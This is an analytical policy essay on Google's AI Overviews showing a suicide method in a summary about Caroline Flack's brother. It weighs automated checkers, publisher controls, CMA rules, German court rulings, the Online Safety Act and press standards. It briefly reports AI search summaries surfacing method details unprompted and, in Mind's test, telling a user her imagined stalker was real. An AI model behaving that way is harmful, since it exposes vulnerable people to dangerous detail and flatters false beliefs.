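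Google could instruct Gemini to leave out suicide methods, but language models don't always follow instructions. A second model could check each finished summary and block any that contained details of a method. No published study appears to have tested this on search summaries, but researchers have tried something similar with newspaper articles.

In *Applying language models for suicide prevention*, Elyoseph, Levkovich and colleagues (2025) used ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus to assess 40 articles about suicide from Israel's two most widely read newspapers. The models answered yes-or-no questions based on the World Health Organization's guidelines, such as whether the headline mentioned suicide and whether the article described the method in detail. Two psychology students scored the same articles independently.

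The researchers measured agreement on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), on which they counted anything from 0.75 to 0.9 as good.

| Raters compared | Agreement on the overall score |
|---|---|
| The two students | 0.92 |
| ChatGPT-4 and each student | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Claude Opus and each student | 0.73 and 0.78 |
| ChatGPT-4 and Claude Opus | 0.68 |

The models did worst on the study's complexity questions, which include whether an article blames a suicide on a single cause. ChatGPT-4 scored the articles significantly higher on these questions than the students did, and Claude Opus scored them significantly lower. All four raters gave similar scores on whether articles included prevention information. That makes sense, because it is easier to see whether an article mentions prevention than to decide whether it "insinuates" a cause.

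Claude Opus was also harsher overall. The researchers suggest this may be because they wrote the instructions for ChatGPT and reused them for Claude. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

In *A Scalable AI-Based System for Evaluating and Enhancing Responsible Media Coverage*, Levi-Belz and Elyoseph (2026) had an AI system score and rewrite articles. They used 120 articles in English, Hebrew and French. Before the rewriting, the system's agreement with human experts was 0.77. The rewriting raised average adherence to the guidelines from about 45% to about 85%, and a new set of human raters confirmed the improvement.

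This is encouraging for Google, which could have a faulty summary rewritten instead of blocking it. But the researchers were testing their own system, and an average of 85% means the rewritten articles still missed some guidelines. The published summary of the study doesn't list them or mention whether the rewriting introduced factual errors.

Neither study shows how often a model would miss a suicide method. Both report agreement on overall scores, and method detail was only one of the 13 questions that Elyoseph and colleagues scored. A model's overall scores could closely match people's even if it answered that question poorly. The question was whether the article described the method "in detail", so a summary that only named the method could pass. Google would need to use the stricter, simpler question of whether the text states or implies how the person died.

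### What a good checker would miss

Suppose Google's software writes 10,000 summaries about deaths, and 300 of them include details of a suicide method. A checker catches 95% of those 300 and wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,700. These rates are invented for illustration.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains method detail | 285 | 15 | 300 |
| Harmless | 194 | 9,506 | 9,700 |
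| Total | 479 | 9,521 | 10,000 |

Before the check, 3% of the summaries contained details of a suicide method. Of those that passed, only about 0.16% did. The check wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless summaries, but there were so many more harmless summaries than harmful ones that about two in five of those flagged were harmless.

If Google improved the writing first, a larger share of the checker's flags would be false alarms. If only 30 of the 10,000 summaries contained method detail, the same checker would catch 28 or 29 of them and wrongly flag 199 others, so only about one flag in eight would be correct. Someone looking only at the flags might decide that the checker was useless, even though it would miss only one or two harmful summaries.

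The number of summaries is also a poor measure of how many people saw them. Most of the 15 misses might concern people hardly anyone looks up, or one might concern a television presenter's brother on the day news of his death breaks. Google should therefore make the checker stricter for searches that are suddenly popular, even if that causes more false alarms.

Elyoseph and colleagues recommend having a trained person review the articles a model flags. A newspaper can do this before it publishes, but Google writes overviews while someone waits for the results. Google would need an automatic response, such as rewriting the summary, using fixed wording like the safe example above, or showing no overview. People could review a sample of the flags later and correct the checker.

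The researchers also suggest a filter on the reader's device, like a spam filter for email. Agarwal and Sen's browser extension showed that software can hide overviews before people see them. A filter would give vulnerable people some control without waiting for Google, but only if they knew about it and installed it before they needed it.

### What blocking too much would cost

A missing overview usually delays someone checking a rumour by a few seconds. The news stories are still on the page, and the people in Agarwal and Sen's experiment who saw no overviews didn't seem to miss them. The loss would be greater if Google's filter reacted to the subject of suicide and not just to method detail, because it could then block summaries that might help someone, such as those about warning signs or how to support a bereaved friend.

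Historians have a better complaint, because someone researching a disputed death from the 1930s may need to know the method to understand the dispute. A rule about recent deaths would not affect them, but a checker applied to every death would. They would still have ordinary links and books, so they would lose only convenience. Google could reasonably let summaries name a method in old cases where it matters to the answer, without explaining how it worked.

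Bereaved families could lose more, and they may not all want the same thing. Some would be horrified to find the details of a relative's death at the top of a search page. Others may be campaigning about a hospital's failure or a dangerous product, and want people to know what happened. If Google hid every summary about the death, their campaign would be harder to find. A summary that described the failure but left out the method would serve them better than none.

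False alarms could also hurt families. If a checker mistook a fatal accident for a suicide and Google added a helpline number, readers might wrongly conclude that the person had died by suicide. Google could reduce this risk by showing the same short line about support on all summaries of recent deaths. Some readers would find it out of place when a 95-year-old had died in her sleep, but that seems a minor drawback.

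### What publishers can withhold

Publishers can already limit what Google takes from their pages in several ways. Google's *Robots meta tag, data-nosnippet, and X-Robots-Tag specifications* explains three instructions they can put in a page's code.

The first, `nosnippet`, stops Google from showing any extract from the page and from using its text as direct input for AI Overviews and AI Mode. It covers one page at a time, so a newspaper could apply it to a single story about a suicide. But the story would then appear in the ordinary results without an extract, and might lose readers.

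The second, `max-snippet`, limits the number of characters in the extract and how much text Google can use as direct input for its AI features. It is poorly suited to this purpose because Google doesn't promise to take the characters from any particular part of the page, so a short extract could still include the method. The limit also doesn't apply where a publisher has separately given Google permission, for example in a licence agreement.

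The third, `data-nosnippet`, marks a passage that Google should leave out of extracts. An editor could put it around one sentence and leave the rest of the story available. The specifications explicitly mention input to AI Overviews for the other two instructions, but for this one they mention only extracts. However, Google's *AI features and your website* lists `data-nosnippet` among the ways to limit what Search shows from a page, so it probably works for overviews too. Google may still use anything the publisher has repeated in structured data, the labelled information that websites supply for search engines.

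Google sees these instructions only when its software visits the page, so an editor who adds one an hour after publication has to wait for the next visit. The same delay may explain why Google cited the Times for a detail that the newspaper's story no longer contained.

A publisher can ask Google to revisit a changed page. Google also has a public form for reporting search results that no longer match the page they link to. Either might have helped the Times, if the paper had cut the detail and known that Google was still repeating it. It is unclear whether these requests also change an AI Overview.

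In June 2026 Google began testing a fourth option, a switch that removes a whole site, or a section of one, from its AI search features. By 1 September it was available worldwide, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Global* (2026). Google says that opting out does not affect a site's ranking in the ordinary results.

The opt-out switch is too slow for breaking news. Google's *Search generative AI control* says content generally disappears from the AI features within one or two days after the change goes live, though some may take longer. A newspaper that opted out just after Agius's search might still have been supplying the method to AI Overviews when Press Gazette looked.

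The more basic problem with all of these controls is that every newspaper that printed the detail would have had to use them, including those that saw nothing wrong with printing it. Google warns publishers that content from other sites will still appear and may be similar to theirs. If the Times had kept its story out of the summary, Google could have taken the method from Metro. An editor worried enough to hide a sentence from Google could instead delete it, which would also protect the newspaper's own readers.

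### What the competition regulator requires

The Competition and Markets Authority has given publishers stronger rights over Google's AI features, though for commercial reasons. In October 2025 it designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, which lets the regulator set rules for Google's conduct there. It imposed its rules for publishers' content on 3 June 2026.

The CMA's *Google search publisher conduct requirement* (2026) requires Google to give publishers effective controls over the use of their content in its AI features. Google must also explain how it uses that content, provide figures on how people engage with it, and take reasonable steps to attribute it clearly and accurately. It must not show publishers less favourably in the ordinary results because they opt out.

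Most of these duties took effect six months after the decision, on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let publishers withhold individual pages from AI answers. A newspaper should then be able to keep one story about a suicide out of an overview while still showing an extract from it in the ordinary results, which `nosnippet` doesn't allow.

Some respondents to the consultation wanted finer or content-based controls, but the CMA saw no convincing case for them. It also rejected separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, partly because too many controls could confuse publishers. A newspaper therefore has no right to allow its story in one feature but not the other.

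Google had opposed controls for individual pages, arguing that its software would have to visit pages constantly and that publishers' choices about single pages might not fix systematic problems with accuracy. The CMA had seen no evidence that constant visits would be needed. The concern about single pages also applies to suicide methods, because a publisher can remove only its own page from the sources, while Google controls what the summary says.

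The duty to attribute content accurately might push Google to notice when a cited page, such as the Times page, no longer supports a summary. But Google could comply by citing Metro instead and leaving the method in the overview, because the duty doesn't require Google to keep harmful details out.

The regulator also decided against a special complaints process for publishers whose content Google attributes wrongly. It thought this would be too burdensome, because Google's index covers several billion websites. It pointed instead to the existing thumbs up and thumbs down buttons, but acknowledged that publishers can't see the data the buttons produce.

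### Removing summaries one at a time

The Guardian's investigation of health summaries provides an example of Google acting on complaints. Pancreatic Cancer UK, the Eve Appeal, the British Liver Trust and Mind supplied the newspaper's examples of misleading medical information, according to the Patient Information Forum's *Mind charity launches first global inquiry into AI and mental health*.

Google withdrew the overviews for two questions, one about normal liver blood test results and the other about liver function tests. Gizmodo reports that the overviews gave many numbers with little context and did not account for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality. Some experts worried that a person with liver disease might think their results were normal and delay further care.

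Google removed the summaries for particular phrases but kept them for health searches in general, according to Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Google AI Health Overviews May Fail Patients When Medical Advice Matters Most* noted that slightly reworded searches could still produce an overview for a short time.

A Google spokesperson told Gizmodo that the company's clinicians had reviewed the examples the Guardian found, and that much of the information "was not inaccurate" and matched what good websites said. The spokesperson said that when overviews lack context, Google works on broad improvements and also takes action under its policies where appropriate.

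The problem needs broad improvements, and outsiders can't see how many Google has made. But the rest of the company's defence, which relies on accuracy and good sources, would also excuse the Flack summary.

Rosie Weatherley, Mind's information content manager, criticised Google's approach as "whack-a-mole". She and her colleagues had given themselves 20 minutes to try searches that people with mental health problems often make. Within two minutes, by her account, Google had told one colleague that her imagined stalker was real and another that 60% of benefit claims for mental health conditions involved malingering. If a few people can find several serious errors that quickly, Google is unlikely to keep up by removing each one after someone reports it.

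It would work even less well for news of a death. People ask about normal liver results every day, so a late correction still protects many future searchers. Interest in Paul Flack was probably highest in the first few days, and Google's summary still showed the method a day and a half after Agius saw it. By the time Google dealt with a complaint, most of the people who would ever see the summary might already have seen it, and the next death would prompt new searches for a different name.

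Complaints also depend on someone noticing the problem. Agius knew the guidelines and had a professional audience on LinkedIn, but most people who see such a summary have neither. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when AI health guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform and independent researchers can't measure the consequences. Google's feedback button doesn't solve this, because the reports go only to Google.

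Removing summaries after complaints is still worthwhile as a last resort. Google could make it more useful by treating each complaint as a sign that similar summaries may have the same problem. After a complaint about the summary for "Caroline Flack brother", it should check other wordings of the search, AI Mode, and summaries of other recent deaths.

### What Mind's commission has produced

The Guardian's findings also led Mind to set up a commission on AI and mental health, which Mind (2026) announced on 20 February. The commission held its launch event in July and planned to collect evidence from August to November. Its interim report is due in January 2027 and its final report, with recommendations, in July 2027, according to Mind's *Mental Health in the Age of AI commission*. So by early December 2026 the commission had issued a call for evidence but no findings.

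The commission's board includes Mind's chief executive, a consultant psychiatrist, a lived experience researcher, a professor of AI and the director of the Online Safety Act Network. They are asking how AI affects inequalities in support and how people look for help, and how to keep people safe when they use AI for their mental health. None of these questions is directly about news summaries. Someone who searches for a celebrity's brother isn't using AI for their mental health, and may not have meant to use AI at all, so the commission could easily overlook cases like this one unless someone submits them as evidence.

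Other charities want the government to act sooner. In November 2026 Liver UK (2026) joined Macmillan, Cancer Research UK and others in an open letter, led by the Patient Information Forum, to the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan. They asked for safety standards for AI-generated health information, details of support services for people who use it, and monitoring of its effects on patients. Standards written for medical answers might not cover a news summary that gives a suicide method, unless the government defined health information broadly enough to include it.

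## Whether AI Overviews should be held to press standards

Google can write a safer summary or show none, but no British rule clearly obliges it to do either. Lois Sparkes of Mind thinks one should. She told Tobitt that AI Overviews covering news must meet the same standards as traditional media, and that "safeguarding measures don't match the scale of the companies making money from them". Her argument can be set out like this:

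1. An AI Overview on a news query does the work of a news report.
2. Standards for reporting suicide exist because of the effect on readers, which doesn't depend on who publishes the detail.
3. Present rules do not make Google follow those standards.
4. Google could apply the standards to summaries that software writes.
5. So the standards should apply to AI Overviews on news queries.

Each numbered point is close to something Sparkes said or has to assume, although she did not number them herself. Most of the argument is sound. Its weak point is the word "standards", because British newspapers, broadcasters and charities have different ones.

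### Whether Google only relays the news

Agius used Google as she might have used a news site. Most people who see an overview don't click through to anything else, so it serves as their news report.

One objection to holding AI Overviews to press standards is that a search engine only passes on what others have published. In a statement about a German case, quoted in Security Management, Google said its overviews are "designed to reflect the information that exists on the web". It also said in that dispute that "people can dig deeper and verify", according to The Decoder (2026). The objection has some merit, because Google sent nobody to Norfolk Coroner's Court and had no way to ring the coroner and check.

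But someone who relays news can still edit it. A radio presenter who reviews the morning's newspapers is passing on other people's reporting, but the broadcasting rules still apply to the programme. Google's software selected, reworded and arranged the facts about Paul Flack's death.

### What courts have ruled

Courts have started to consider whether an AI Overview is Google's own statement, mostly in German cases about false claims. The fullest ruling is LG München I (2026), issued on 28 May by a regional court in Munich. Google's overviews had linked two publishing companies to subscription scams. The court ordered Google to stop and held it directly responsible for the text.

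Its main reason was that the overviews contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. Its other reasons were that the overviews answered the query in their own words, under headings that none of those pages used, and that Google alone controlled the algorithms.

Google argued that sensible users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court replied by citing a German press law rule about people who read only the front page, which makes a publisher liable for a front-page statement that makes sense by itself, even if the article inside would correct it. The judges added that if users had to check every link, the overview would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

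Some of this applies to the Flack summary. According to Agius, it also sorted the material under its own subheadings, and a person who read only the opening would have taken suicide as an established fact. If the newspapers had called the cause provisional and the overview dropped that word, Google introduced the certainty itself.

The main reason for the Munich ruling doesn't apply here, though, because newspapers had printed the details about Paul Flack and nobody has said they were false. The court expected Google to compare its text with the sources, and the Flack summary would probably have passed that comparison, except that it was more certain than its sources. The ruling is also preliminary. Google said it would appeal, as Connor reported for the broadcaster DW, and no appeal decision had come to light by early December 2026.

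Four days later a Berlin court took the opposite view. LG Berlin II (2026) concerned a perfume company that objected to AI answers listing cheap imitations of its scents. The published judgment leaves out the search company's name, but the two features it describes match AI Overviews and AI Mode. The court held that an ordinary user understands such a text as a new format for search results and does not expect the search company to be creating its own content. It also found that the search company did not steer the content of the answers, because that depended on what other people had published.

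The Berlin court was applying trademark law, where the test is whether a company uses a brand name in its own commercial communication. Google could be the author of a sentence about perfume without advertising perfume, so the two outcomes are compatible. But the courts' reasoning conflicts, because the Berlin judges also said that Google did not adopt the content as its own, and the Munich judges said it did.

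Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a German law firm's comparison of the two judgments, finds the Berlin approach closer to how AI search works. It warns that treating every answer as the provider's own could encourage companies to block too much. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026) describes the German rulings as converging on liability, but does not discuss the Berlin judgment.

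| Court and date | Subject | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 10 September 2025 | An AI Overview | Liability possible in principle, but the summary was not false, so the claim failed |
| Hamburg, 23 September 2025 | A chatbot's false statement | The court applied personality rights, which protect reputation |
| Hamm, 12 May 2026 | A claim under unfair-competition law | A similar duty; appeal to the Federal Court of Justice allowed |
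| Munich, 28 May 2026 | AI Overviews with false claims about two publishers | Google's own statement |
| Berlin, 1 June 2026 | AI search answers naming perfume brands | Not the company's own content |
| Delaware, 24 July 2026 | Google's former chatbot, Bard | Not decided; the case can go ahead |

Vetrugno lists the Hamburg and Hamm decisions, and PPC Land explains how the Frankfurt case ended. The appeal from the Hamm decision could allow Germany's highest civil court to settle some of these questions.

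American courts have not got as far. The Delaware judge refused to dismiss a defamation claim by the activist Robby Starbuck, but relied on ordinary defamation principles and left the new questions about AI for later, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). A Minnesota solar company, Wolf River Electric, sued Google in March 2025 over false claims in its AI search answers, as PPC Land reported. No ruling in that case on whose statements the claims were has come to light, nor has any British ruling on the question.

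Sparkes's argument doesn't depend on who wins these cases. Even if the Berlin court is right and people understand that software compiled the text from other websites, they have still read the suicide method.

### Whether the newspapers should answer for it

Newspapers published the details first, so perhaps enforcement should apply only to them. That would be the simplest solution if it worked. If every newspaper had left out the method, Google would have had nothing to summarise, and the newspapers' own readers would have been safer too.

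Asking publishers to remove the method from their articles would work only if all of them complied, because Google needs only one source. They don't have to comply. The Editors' Code probably allowed newspapers to name the method, so IPSO could not have forced them to remove it, and some publishers belong to no regulator.

Blaming Google does not excuse the Daily Star, because anyone who chooses to show readers a detail that could harm them has a reason to leave it out.

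A better objection to the second premise is that a few lines in a search summary may do less harm than the news coverage that researchers have studied. The reason for the standard would still apply, though, even if the expected harm were smaller. A short newspaper item would also do less harm than a long one, but the charities ask journalists to leave the method out of both.

### What IPSO and the Online Safety Act cover

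IPSO has no jurisdiction over Google. Its authority comes from contracts with the publishers that join it, and Google has not joined. Someone could complain to IPSO about the Daily Star's subheading, but not about an overview that repeated it.

Google has legal duties under the Online Safety Act 2023, which Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, enforces. The Act covers search services, such as Google Search, that let people search more than one website or database. It defines search results as content that a search engine presents in response to a user's search, which seems to include AI Overviews.

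The government and Ofcom have said much the same about AI services in general. In a parliamentary answer, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025), the minister for AI said that the Act regulates AI services that "search live websites to provide results". Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a chatbot falls outside the Act if it doesn't search multiple websites, doesn't connect users with one another and can't produce pornography. AI Overviews draw on many websites, so they don't seem to qualify for this exemption.

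In *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), Ofcom uses Google's AI Overviews as its example of an AI search summary, but takes no view on whether any specific provider of such a tool is a regulated search service. Google would still find it hard to argue that text inside its own results page falls outside the Act.

Even if the Act covers the overview, the duties depend on what kind of content it contains.

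**Illegal content.** Search services must use proportionate systems to minimise the risk of anyone encountering the most serious illegal material, including content that breaks the law against encouraging or assisting suicide. That offence requires intention. If software produced the content, the test under the Act is the state of mind of whoever controls the software. Nobody has suggested that Google meant to encourage suicide, and a summary of a news story would not normally show such an intention.

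**Content harmful to children.** Search services must also minimise the risk of children encountering content that encourages, promotes or gives instructions for suicide. Naming a method does none of these. Explaining how it worked comes closer, but describing a medical effect is not the same as giving instructions. The Act also has a wider category for content that presents a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of children. This category probably offers the best legal argument against the Flack summary, but anyone making it would have to show that a few lines about one death created such a risk, which would be hard to show from the research on imitation.

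**Lawful content seen by adults.** The Act gives search services no general duty to protect adults from lawful material about suicide. Samaritans' *Online Excellence Programme* (2025) rightly criticises the Act for limiting its strongest protections to under-18s. It also lists artificial intelligence among the areas the Act leaves out, which is too sweeping, since Ofcom and the government say the Act covers some AI search. An adult who searched for "Caroline Flack brother" and saw the suicide method had no protection under the Act.

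The Act's definition of search content excludes pages on a recognised news publisher's site, full copies of the publisher's articles, and links to them. Google therefore has no safety duty under these rules over its link to the Daily Star's story. An overview is neither a full copy nor a link, so the exclusion probably doesn't cover it, and Google could in theory be responsible for paraphrasing the story. This has no practical effect here, because the paraphrase does not seem to breach any of the duties.

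Ofcom's later work has not obviously changed this. It consulted on updated illegal content codes for search services until 24 April 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Office of Communications closes consultation on Draft Updated Illegal content Codes*. Taylor Wessing's *Ofcom publishes guidance on AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act* (2026) says Ofcom would be asked to set out what it expects of the chatbots it regulates. In June, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2026) announced research on AI chatbots related to its duties under the Act. These steps concern illegal material or chatbots, whereas the Flack summary was lawful and appeared in a search result.

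Premise 3 is therefore true, or nearly true. Google has duties about suicide content that newspapers don't have, although some critics imply that it is unregulated. But those duties don't cover the kind of detail that Samaritans and Mind ask newspapers to leave out.

### How Google describes its duties

Before AI Overviews launched, Google itself distinguished illegal content from content that is harmful but legal. Google's *Regulation 28* (2024) is a letter of 13 February to a London coroner, who had written to the company the previous December about a woman's death. The coroner was concerned about a forum where people exchanged information about suicide.

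Google replied that content promoting or glorifying suicide is often "legal but harmful, rather than illegal". It said it would remove a specific page from its results after a valid legal request, but that the law did not require search engines to remove many websites that feature suicide content. Google said it supported the aims of the Online Safety Act and expected it to clarify when a search engine must limit access to content.

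Google is unlikely to accept that the Act requires it to trim a news summary. In May 2026, it denied that listing a suicide forum in its results broke the Act, even though illegal encouragement is much more likely on such a forum than in a newspaper's report of an inquest.

Sparkes can make more use of what Google says in the letter about its voluntary measures. Google told the coroner that it tries to avoid showing people "potentially harmful results that they are not explicitly seeking". It also recognised the importance of giving users more protection than the law requires. Agius was not explicitly seeking a method of suicide, so the summary she saw fell short of Google's own aim, regardless of its legal duties.

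But the letter also gives examples of what Google's rule on dangerous content bans, namely instructions for suicide and material that promotes self-harm. These examples support the narrow reading, which would allow a news summary to name a method. The letter was about features such as autocomplete, though, and Google may apply the rule differently to text it writes itself.

### Which press standard

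If Google agreed to follow press standards, it would still have to decide which ones. Sparkes wants regulators to apply the standards of traditional media and companies to follow "industry-standard reporting guidance". These are different requests, because the charities' guidance is stricter than the Editors' Code but is not binding.

A critic could object to either standard. If Google had to follow only the Code, it could probably go on naming methods, and Sparkes would have gained little. If it had to follow the charities' guidance, the law would hold Google to a stricter standard than the newspapers that supplied its facts. A compulsory rule for Google would also be stricter because newspapers can choose whether to join a regulator.

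The Code might be stricter for an overview than for a newspaper, though. IPSO's test is whether readers need the detail. A newspaper reporting the opening of an inquest can argue that the method was part of what the court heard, but an overview answering the search "Caroline Flack brother" needs to report less, so the same detail could be excessive there.

Broadcasting rules are a better model than newspaper rules. Ofcom's Broadcasting Code bars television and radio programmes from including methods of suicide unless it is justified both editorially and by the context, and broadcasters can't opt out. Broadcasters are also traditional media, so a similar rule for AI Overviews would give Sparkes what she literally asked for.

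It would also suit the way people come across an overview. One of the usual reasons for regulating television and radio more closely than newspapers is that they can show people material they never chose to see, and a paragraph at the top of a search page can do the same. The comparison isn't perfect, because a person searching has asked for something, though Agius had not asked for the method.

### Applying a standard when no editor sees the text

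Press standards rely on an editor reading a story before publishing it, but nobody at Google reads an overview before it appears. According to LG Berlin II, the software writes a new text for each search, so the same search may produce different answers. There is therefore no fixed article for an editor to approve or for IPSO to judge.

This makes complaints awkward. The Munich publishers had to support their case with saved copies of what had appeared on screen. They wrote to Google on 2 February 2026, and when Google replied that it couldn't process complaints sent to that address, they used its online form. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information. Three weeks is a long wait for a company whose reputation is at stake, and after a death it would cover most of the period when people are searching for the news.

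A regulator could avoid these problems by judging the system rather than each summary. The Online Safety Act already works this way, since it requires search services to have proportionate systems but doesn't require every result to be perfect. Ofcom could ask how often Google's overviews of recent deaths included method detail, how Google tested for it and how quickly it fixed failures. One bad summary would be evidence of a problem but not automatically a breach.

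Some parts of press regulation would still be hard to automate. Experienced editors disagree about whether a detail is excessive or in the public interest, and nobody has shown that software can judge this reliably.

When a search doesn't ask how someone died, the overview can leave out the method without weighing anything. Harder judgements arise mainly when someone asks about the method or when it matters to public safety. In those cases, Google could show ordinary links to publishers, who have already made their own decisions and can defend them. So the fourth premise holds for a simple rule, but not for the whole Editors' Code.

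### Whether a rule would hide true information

Sparkes's critics could accept the argument so far and still object that the details were true. A court heard them in public, and newspapers lawfully printed them. Under a rule against repeating them, the state would be telling a search engine to leave out facts.

The Munich court considered Google's freedom of expression, though in a case about false claims. PPC Land reports that it gave Google's interest less weight because the opinion came from an algorithm and didn't express a person's conviction. The judges also saw AI search as mainly a commercial activity. This reasoning doesn't address the other half of the objection, which is that readers have an interest in receiving true information, and that interest is just as strong when software wrote it.

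Readers would lose little, however, because a rule about what goes in the summary would not remove any articles from the web or from Google's results. The court held that an AI Overview "is by no means essential for using the internet", because the links already make the material easy to find.

The more serious danger is that a narrow rule would end up restricting more than intended. A company facing fines might find it cheaper to suppress every summary that mentions suicide, even the helpful ones. Samaritans cites a University of Leeds review that cautions against blanket removal of such content, and quotes a researcher who says the same material can help one person and harm another. A regulator with power over how Google summarises lawful news might also come under pressure to use it on other subjects, such as deaths in custody, where the government has its own reasons to prefer less detail.

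These are good reasons to write the rule narrowly. It could cover only the method of a suicide, apply only when the user hasn't searched for it, and exempt links. It could also require Google to publish how many summaries it blocks, so that outsiders could tell whether it was suppressing too much. Ofcom already enforces a broader restriction on broadcasters, and television news still covers suicides and the failures behind them.

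With those limits, Sparkes's conclusion seems right. It supports a duty to keep details of suicide methods out of overviews for ordinary news searches, but not the whole of press regulation. Google could adopt that rule on its own. Making it compulsory would be harder, because the Act doesn't clearly cover lawful details seen by adults, and Ofcom says any change to its powers is a matter for the government and Parliament.
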